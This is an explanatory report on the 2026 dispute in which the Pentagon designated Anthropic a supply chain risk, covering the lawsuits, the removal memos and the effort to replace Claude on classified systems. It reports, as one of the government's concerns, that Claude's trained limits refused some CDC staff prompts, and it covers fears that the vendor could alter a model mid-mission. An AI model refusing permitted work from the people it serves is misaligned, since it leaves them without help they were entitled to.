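# Why the US Air Force told contractors in August 2026 to hold off removing Anthropic software

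## How the Pentagon came to ban Anthropic

In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force wrote to many of the country's biggest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Within a month the Air Force told the same contractors to "stand by", meaning that they did not have to remove anything for the time being. No official explanation has come to light, and people still disagree about the reason. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the mandate to purge Anthropic across the whole department was absolute. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, under the title *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

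On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same afternoon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) would designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from certain contracts. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) described it as a label officials typically put on foreign adversaries.

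The Pentagon buys from prime contractors, which sign contracts directly with the government and are supplied by subcontractors. Claude mostly reached the military through other firms' platforms, and many contractors had also built it into their products or used it to write them. Cutting off Anthropic therefore meant giving orders to many companies that had no part in the dispute.

### The contract and the two restrictions

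US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its tools also ran inside Maven, a system that helps analysts sift intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

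The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

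Pentagon officials have given differing accounts of where the restrictions came from. Senior officials told the Times that Anthropic presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, which months of argument reduced to two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told the online publication Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found the 25 pages in contracts the department had already signed, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. If he is right, the Pentagon was the party trying to change the deal, rather than Anthropic. The court record fits his account better, since it describes the restrictions as the status quo for two years. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for the original terms, although the $200 million agreement came six months into Trump's term.

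### From the meeting to the letter

On 24 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth at the Pentagon. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which makes missiles but does not tell the government how it may fire them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or had been compromised.

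Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or, he said, might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they would treat Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and something they could not do without.

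Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. The company also complained that new contract language, offered as a compromise, contained legal wording that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" trying to dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational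 decisions of the United States military" and directing his department to make the designation. He went further than Trump by barring all contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military, effective immediately, from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which would end in late August.

After the posts, Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. His letter, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March and cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252. A separate notice of the same date, which Anthropic contested in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote in an email, "I think we are very close here." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District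 of California later found that email hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### What each side argued

Michael's practical complaint was that nobody can list in advance every exception a department of three million people will need. He described working through scenarios with Anthropic's negotiators. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. He said the negotiators granted an exception for this. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He said they told him to call whenever he needed an exception, which would be impractical in that time. Anthropic called this description "patently false". Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it, and he made substantially the same claim in a court declaration, which dated the conversation to 4 December 2025.

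A second grievance concerned trust in Anthropic after the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said a senior Anthropic executive had afterwards asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military had used Claude, how the model had figured in the operation. He took the question as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw its software, or block a use it disliked, in the middle of a mission. Anthropic called that account false too and said it had held only routine technical discussions with partners. The court record appears to describe the same episode without naming the operation. It contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

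In his memo, Michael turned this distrust into a technical claim, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation and leave the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The evidence favors Anthropic on this point. The company showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into use. The government's lawyers then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. That is harder to rule out, though the court noted that many other software vendors could do the same.

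The government still had a serious case, and a federal appeals court accepted it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic trains limits into Claude itself, and that these limits had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military planner could reasonably worry about a similar refusal in wartime, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

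In May Michael also told a Times reporter that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying too heavily on a single AI producer, even one that seemed to be ahead of its competitors. That is a good reason to buy from several companies, but a weaker one for labeling one of them a security risk.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on the evening of the posts, that today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them in such weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, agreed that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and called the company's limits reasonable. Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon does not fully answer this argument.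 A missile maker leaves the choice of target to the government, but it also knows fairly well what its missile will do, and Anthropic was saying that it did not yet know this about Claude. The comparison does count against Anthropic's demand for a contractual prohibition, because a supplier with doubts can instead warn its customer and let the customer take the risk.

The disagreement over surveillance centered on the word "lawful". Amodei feared that the government could buy publicly available data and use AI to piece together the attitudes and loyalties of many citizens, and he thought existing law had not caught up with this. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not remove the danger. Michael found the complaint odd coming from an industry that itself buys databases and scrapes the internet. He also said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. He believed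 that the law and the government's own rules should set the limits, and that a supplier should not add its own.

None of this explains why the Pentagon needed a designation when it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's systems off Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at a hearing in May that declining to do business was exactly the kind of less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". In the California case, the government argued more specifically that ordinary purchasing decisions would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor whose software is inside products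 that other companies sell to the military. That is the best argument for using the special statutes, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

### The two statutes

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association critical of the ban, traces Hegseth's determination to both statutes. The statutes overlap a good deal but differ in who can use them and on what.

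Congress wrote the law that became § 3252 after concluding in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. Only the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force may use it, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. After that, the department can bar a supplier from competing for a contract, or direct a contractor to keep that supplier out of its subcontracts.

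These powers apply only to "covered systems" and to information technology that the Pentagon buys to put inside them. Covered systems are national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work, commanding forces or operating a weapon. The defense procurement rule *239.7302 Applicability* likewise limits the power to purchases of information technology for covered systems.

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary, it lets the head of an agency keep risky information technology out of the agency by barring contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency. The power extends beyond national security systems. The agency head must make much the same written findings. The agency head must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can do so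 after acting if an urgent security interest justifies it.

The statutes also define risk differently, with § 3252 covering what "an adversary" might do to a system and § 4713 covering what "any person" might do. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the rulings conflict. The § 4713 case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

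Both statutes let officials decide what the government buys and what its suppliers may use to fill the order, so neither covers a contractor's unrelated civilian business, such as selling software to a bank. Anthropic made this point within hours of Hegseth's post. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reached the same view on 2 March, before the formal letter arrived. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no basis in statute.

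### One firm, two clients

A hypothetical engineering firm writes software for an Air Force command-and-control system as a subcontractor to a large prime contractor. It also builds a stock-ordering tool for a supermarket chain. Its programmers use Claude on both jobs.

A command-and-control system is a national security system, so with both designations in force the Air Force job falls under both statutes. The Pentagon can direct the prime contractor to exclude Anthropic, the prime contractor passes the instruction down, and the firm has to finish the work with another tool. If the military job were a payroll program instead, it would probably not count as a national security system and § 3252 would not apply, but § 4713 still could, because the firm would still be working for the agency. The supermarket job is outside both statutes in either case, so a programmer barred from using Claude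 on the Air Force job may lawfully use it there.

The difficult cases are those in which the same use of Claude serves both jobs. For example, the firm may have used Claude last year to write a code library that is now in both products, or its accountants may use Claude for the whole company's books. Mayer Brown advised contractors to sort their uses into direct work on government contracts, indirect support for the business as a whole, and purely commercial work. Defense procurement rules help a little with the indirect group, since they exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, but they do not resolve the case of the shared library. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about Anthropic-assisted work already in their products.

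The firm also has to consider how the Pentagon might react. The Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires, and the court observed that it could enforce Hegseth's broader demand by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A small subcontractor might never learn why it stopped getting work. After the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by attorneys at Blank Rome, suggested that contractors assess whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, including on the supermarket job, which neither statute covers.

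## First court rulings and the Pentagon's removal memos

Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a risk did not specify what military staff and contractors had to remove or by when. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, specified both in a memo dated 6 March. Within three weeks a federal judge had blocked part of the ban, and on 2 April Davies issued a second memo with a later deadline. The Air Force was working to that deadline in July, so it matters what legal authority the Pentagon still had when she set it.

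### The 6 March memo

Davies gave senior commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks, because the company's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk". According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, these included systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". She also told staff to take Anthropic off the lists of approved products and vendors.

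Companies working for the Pentagon had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on that work. A court brief that TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed in support of Anthropic describes the procedure. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors and had to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". Each contractor then had to sign a statement that it had fully complied.

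The restriction covered the tools a contractor worked with as well as the products it delivered. TechNet wrote that a company had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". That is hard to answer because programmers who use Claude to write code do not always record which lines it wrote, and nobody can cleanly extract those lines later. Some members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude, which would use up the whole period, but the associations said Pentagon officials were pressing contractors to start complying within days or weeks. The associations were arguing for Anthropic and named no companies or costs, so their brief is better evidence of the kind of trouble contractors had than of its extent.

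Davies ruled out waivers, but she alone could grant a temporary exemption, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The activity had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with no viable alternative. The part of the Pentagon seeking the exemption also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. On that wording, a contractor that could not manage without Claude could not apply itself and would have had to persuade its military customer to apply.

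Ordinary procurement rules are more lenient. Mayer Brown (2026) wrote on 10 March that contractors who discover they have used a product subject to an order under the 2018 supply chain act must report it within three business days and submit a plan to fix it within ten. They may also request a waiver for an individual program. However, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic under that act. The trade associations complained that their members were facing the effects of an exclusion order even though the Pentagon had not taken the steps Congress requires to issue one.

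### Why Anthropic sued in two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, the same day the memo went out to senior leaders. It needed two because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under § 4713, which companies must file within 60 days. That rule does not cover § 3252, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in a federal trial court in San Francisco, its home city. There it could also contest Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Anthropic did not ask the judges in either case to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

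This arrangement favored the government. Mayrell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* that Anthropic had to win in both courts to avoid the effects of being called a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts as long as the § 4713 designation survived.

### The March injunction

Judge Rita Lin heard the San Francisco case on 24 March and two days later granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a disputed government action while the case is decided. To get it, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it.

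In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin concluded that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Officials had accepted the company's restrictions from the beginning, and in her view they set out to punish it only after it took the dispute to the press. Michael's risk memo supported this reading, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

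The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, and that it would have done nothing if the company had accepted them. It also said Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without reprisal. Lin rejected the government's comparison. She said it had to show that it would have taken the same steps against a company that refused the terms but kept quiet, and she thought that in that case it would simply have stopped using Claude.

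This part of the case is closer than Lin's opinion suggests. At the February meeting, before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth had already tied the threatened designation and a wider cutoff from other agencies to the contract terms. That supports the government's account of its motives. But the dispute was already in the press by then, and when Hegseth carried out the threat, he complained at length about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. A purchasing dispute explains neither that language nor why a civilian agency with no interest in weapons had to stop using Claude.

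Lin also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit. The government said it had needed to act quickly, but Lin saw no evidence of urgency, since the Pentagon had worked under the disputed terms for over a year and was allowing six months to remove the products.

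She also read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which would not cover a supplier that openly announces what it will not allow. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Officials had also failed to explain which less intrusive measures they had considered. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said he was not aware of any evidence that Anthropic could alter its products without the Pentagon's consent, and that the Pentagon was still auditing whether it could.

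More importantly for contractors, the same lawyer conceded that the § 3252 designation did not prohibit them from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system. According to Wiley Rein's account of the hearing, the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to do this, but not under that designation. Davies had ordered contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on all Pentagon work, so her memo went further than the designation could support, even before Lin suspended it.

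The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order, and barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the § 3252 designation. It also prohibited "issuing or maintaining any guidance" to employees or contractors that would put these measures into effect. Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek help from a higher court, and told the government to report by 6 April on how it was complying.

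Lin specified that her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from lawfully switching to other AI providers. The Pentagon could therefore comply and still remove Claude from its own systems.

The injunction had a more visible effect on civilian agencies. On 3 April the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the government, withdrew its February announcement that it was dropping Anthropic. GSA (2026) said it would again offer the company's models in its own chat service and on the schedule other agencies buy from.

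### The April appeals ruling

Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation until it decided the case. On 8 April, three judges refused because they thought a suspension would harm the government and the public more than waiting would harm Anthropic. In their *Order* (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them undecided.

The judges regarded Anthropic's losses as mainly financial and uncertain in size. They cited Amodei's public statement that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and his remark to employees that the public saw the company as heroes and had made its app the second most popular in the App Store. They accepted that Anthropic might still lose a significant amount of money and could not recover it later. But they weighed this against the needs of a military at war, and did not want to make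 it "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor." CBS News had reported in March that US forces were using Claude in the war on Iran.

This last argument is only partly convincing. Two weeks earlier, Lin had suspended a designation without requiring the Pentagon to buy anything, and the D.C. Circuit could have done the same. The argument is more convincing for Claude inside contractors' products. Without either designation, the Pentagon would have had to remove Claude through ordinary contract changes, some of which need the contractor's agreement.

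The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and set oral argument for 19 May. They told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. They also asked whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific step under § 4713 that a court could review.

### How both rulings could stand

The two orders were compatible because they concerned separate designations. Lin suspended the one under § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit left the one under § 4713 in force. The Pentagon relied on this distinction again in September. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon called the two designations "distinct agency actions".

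The judges had also answered different questions, since Lin decided that Anthropic would probably win and the D.C. Circuit offered no opinion on that. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) pointed out that the tests for the two kinds of relief look similar, but that courts are stricter when a company asks them to halt a final agency decision. The judges truly disagreed only about harm. Lin thought the government's measures, taken together, could cripple Anthropic and discourage others from speaking about AI safety. The D.C. Circuit, looking at a single designation, saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

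The surviving designation mattered more to contractors. Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* advised them after the March ruling that they still had some duties under § 4713. According to TechNet's brief, these duties are broad because the procurement rules apply a § 4713 determination to anything a contractor uses to perform the covered contract.

Anthropic's victory in San Francisco changed very little for a small military supplier like the engineering firm in the earlier example. The government's concession about Claude Code had already given the firm's programmers most of what the injunction gave them on their Air Force job, and the Pentagon could still rely on § 4713 to make the firm stop using Anthropic's software.

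It was also unclear which designation Davies had been enforcing in March. Lin discussed the memo as part of the § 3252 case, but Anthropic quoted it in its D.C. Circuit brief as evidence that the Pentagon was enforcing the § 4713 designation. Both readings are reasonable because Hegseth had made both determinations on the same day. The Pentagon could drop one legal basis for the removal and continue under the other.

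### The 2 April memo

Davies's second memo is dated 2 April, the day the injunction took effect. She again ordered the removal of all Anthropic software, this time within 180 days of the new date. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the two memos have almost identical wording. The main difference is that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

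Breaking Defense gave no reason for the change, but the most likely one is the injunction. The best evidence is the government's report to Lin, which MLex summarizes in *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). To show that it was complying, the government told Lin that the Pentagon had issued a memo to senior leadership on 2 April. It also said the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". MLex does not name the memo's author, but it is very probably Davies's second memo, because the date and intended readers match.

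News coverage of the court filing also supports this inference. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration had removed "stigmatizing labels" from Anthropic, which fairly describes Davies's change to her memo. If the inference is right, the Pentagon dropped the label that Lin had blocked but kept the removal, relying on Lin's statement that it could change suppliers.

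Mayrell's summary of the same report is harder to reconcile with this. He wrote that the government had rescinded earlier guidance, restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate its services, but the Pentagon was ordering every Anthropic product removed within 180 days. The report covered many agencies, however, and the General Services Administration had restored the products. Mayrell may have been describing what civilian agencies did, while the Pentagon mostly changed its wording. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have restored access for the time being and kept the removal as a longer-term plan.

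The new wording may not have satisfied the injunction. Lin had prohibited any action to "further the purposes" of the designation, and a nearly identical memo could easily look like the same order. The Pentagon had a stronger case for removing the software from its own computers, since she had expressly allowed it to change suppliers. For contractors it needed some other authority, and § 4713 was the obvious one. But Hegseth had also called Anthropic a supply chain risk under that statute, so the Pentagon arguably didn't need to delete the phrase "supply chain risk". Its lawyers may simply have wanted a memo that Lin was less likely to object to.

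On the same day, the government filed notice that it would appeal Lin's ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Yet by 22 April, according to Anthropic's brief, it had not asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, to suspend her injunction during the appeal. The government had requested the seven-day delay so that it could seek that suspension. Perhaps it saw little reason to hurry because the § 4713 designation was in force and the removal was continuing.

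The second memo also moved the deadline. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. Counting 180 days from 6 March gives 2 September, and counting from 2 April gives 29 September. The deadline for the whole department became 29 September, 33 days after Hegseth's original limit. Breaking Defense found that date confirmed on an official website where contractors report their compliance.

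The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated the first memo 5 March, but CBS News, the trade associations and Anthropic all dated it 6 March. If counted from 5 March, the removal period would end on 1 September, the date the Air Force later chose for its contractors. This is probably a coincidence, because the Air Force's research laboratory said it chose that date to leave a margin before the department-wide deadline of 29 September.

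### How the order reached suppliers

General Atomics, which makes the military's Reaper drones, passed the instruction on to its suppliers in a one-page notice (General Atomics, 2026). It told them that Davies had issued a memo titled "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems", that the memo required removal within 180 days, and that the restriction applied to all defense industry contracts. It told suppliers to review the memo and their orders from General Atomics, and to take "appropriate measures, as needed, to comply". It added that it might contact them to check that they had.

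The notice is dated only "April 2026", and General Atomics did not give the date of the memo. The wording suggests it was the first memo, because the company told suppliers that the memo identified Anthropic's products as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", the phrase Davies removed on 2 April. The title is weaker evidence, because although TechNet gives it as the title of the March memo, the two memos match almost word for word and may well share a title.

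Like General Atomics, the trade associations and Anthropic worked from the older text. In briefs filed on 22 April, they discussed the March memo as the Pentagon's current instruction. Breaking Defense reported in July that nobody had previously published the 29 September deadline. Word of Davies's revised memo seems to have spread slowly outside the Pentagon, even though the government had told Lin in early April about a memo with the same date.

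Because of the delay, a supplier that followed the March memo would have planned to finish by 2 September, almost four weeks earlier than the revised order required. It would also have been told that Anthropic was an unacceptable risk, a description the Pentagon had already dropped. General Atomics mentioned neither the court rulings nor the possibility of an exemption. It told suppliers that the notice did not authorize them to depart from the terms of any order, so a supplier whose product depended on Claude had to remove it and still deliver what it had promised.

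## How far the military relied on Claude, and how it was replaced

How hard Claude was to remove depended on where it was used. The armed forces used it directly, mostly to search and summarize information on classified networks, while contractors had built it into their products or used it to write code. Officials and people who worked with the software have described the military's own use in some detail. Much less is known about the contractors' use, although the Air Force sent its July order to them.

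### Claude on the classified networks

In mid-February 2026, Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This was partly because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the military's shared cloud service, according to a defense official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Emil Michael added that Anthropic's rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside large customers. So Claude's being the only model on classified systems does not by itself show that other models could not do the work.

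Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of the existing software that held the data and made large amounts of that data readable. She said it was more like a chatbot than an agent that carries out long tasks alone, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

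Her description fits the intelligence work better than the programming. Pentagon staff also widely used Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). Some had built agents with it to sift through large amounts of data.

The most important system that used Claude was the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir. Maven collects data from many sources, marks places of military interest on a digital map and helps commanders choose targets. Every regional command used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Claude helped analyze the data in Maven, and developers had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks), according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*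 (2026). One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven.

The Pentagon intended to keep Maven. In March, while his department was removing Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding.

Nobody has published a figure for how much the military used Claude, and the Pentagon may not have had one. In February it was still asking its commands to describe their use, and Michael would say only that Indo-Pacific Command was "probably one of the premier users." Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls Claude the department's most widely used frontier model, but its source is a newspaper. Anthropic could not easily have checked the claim, because it cannot see what the military types into Claude.

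Michael gave the bluntest account of the dependence in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He recalls that after he took his worries about the Venezuela raid to Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders realized that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." Michael had a reason to stress this, since it was his main argument against Anthropic's restrictions. But Anthropic and the Pentagon's own technical staff, who disagreed with him about the ban, also described Claude as deeply established.

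The military relied on Claude mainly for classified work. By 1 May, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, but the Pentagon and Anthropic had never agreed on terms for putting Claude there. Most of the department's everyday use of AI therefore probably did not involve Claude.

### Venezuela and Iran

The evidence that Claude was useful in combat is stronger for Iran than for Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, but NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) said NPR had not confirmed this. Michael's story about the raid makes sense only if Claude was involved in some way, but he did not say what it did. In early March, Reuters could not determine whether the military had used Maven in the operation.

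Trump approved the first strikes on Iran around the time he announced the ban, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. The military therefore began removing its main classified AI model at the start of a war in which it was using that model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed in mid-March that Anthropic products were supporting operations in Iran. In late May the military still relied heavily on Claude inside Maven for those operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

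Fortune (2026) described the work as processing intelligence and targeting data, which could mean anything from summarizing reports for an analyst to ranking bombing targets for a commander to choose from. The full extent of Claude's role in targeting is not public. A senior defense official declined to tell Bloomberg whether AI had played any part in a strike on an Iranian primary school, citing an ongoing investigation.

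### Why changing the model takes months

The delay in switching models comes from the work before and after installation. The installation itself is quick; a source close to Palantir called it "simple", and Scientific American put the time at minutes.

An analyst watching a foreign port might use software that collects new reports about the port every night, has Claude pick out the ship movements, and puts them on a map. The Pentagon has to go through roughly five steps to replace Claude with another company's model.

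1. **Security clearance.** The new model must get approval to run on the classified network, as every version of Claude did. Joe Saunders, who runs the military contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months.

2. **New connections.** Engineers have to reconfigure the data that flows into the model. They also have to work out again how to share results in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely too. In the analyst's case, this means reconnecting every source of reports about the port.

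3. **Rewritten prompts.** The instructions that made Claude list ships correctly may work badly with a different model. When the Pentagon tried out rival models in the spring, it found that they answered the same prompts differently and that each did better with its own wording.

4. **Retesting.** Someone must check that the rebuilt workflow still finds the right ships. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, evaluators had tested Claude with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. They would need to do something similar here.

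5. **Retraining.** The analyst has learned which of Claude's answers need a second look. Kahn worried that people in her position would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

The Pentagon had some experience replacing Claude models. Anthropic could not update a model already in use, so each new version had to be tested as a complete replacement. But those replacements also came from Anthropic, and much of the surrounding software presumably stayed the same.

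Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely, partly because people were estimating different things. Defense One's sources thought it might take three months or longer for the military to have such a powerful tool on its classified networks again, and a year or more to fully replace what Claude did. Stanley forecast only when the change would begin. He said on 17 March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, was less concerned. In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, he said the technology was still young enough for other systems to meet the military's overall needs.

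### The replacement, from March to August

Michael had begun looking for alternatives before the ban. He approached OpenAI after the raid in Venezuela, and the company announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. By 9 March, Pentagon officials said both OpenAI and xAI had clearance for classified systems.

The Pentagon began comparing models at the start of March. It recruited 25 heavy users of its AI tools from five regional commands to test which models best supported military operations. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly other companies on a platform separate from Maven. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) also lists xAI's Grok, but it cites Bloomberg, and the version of Bloomberg's report in The Star does not mention xAI. The senior official who described the tests would not share any scores, saying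 only that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic and that the Pentagon had met less resistance than it feared.

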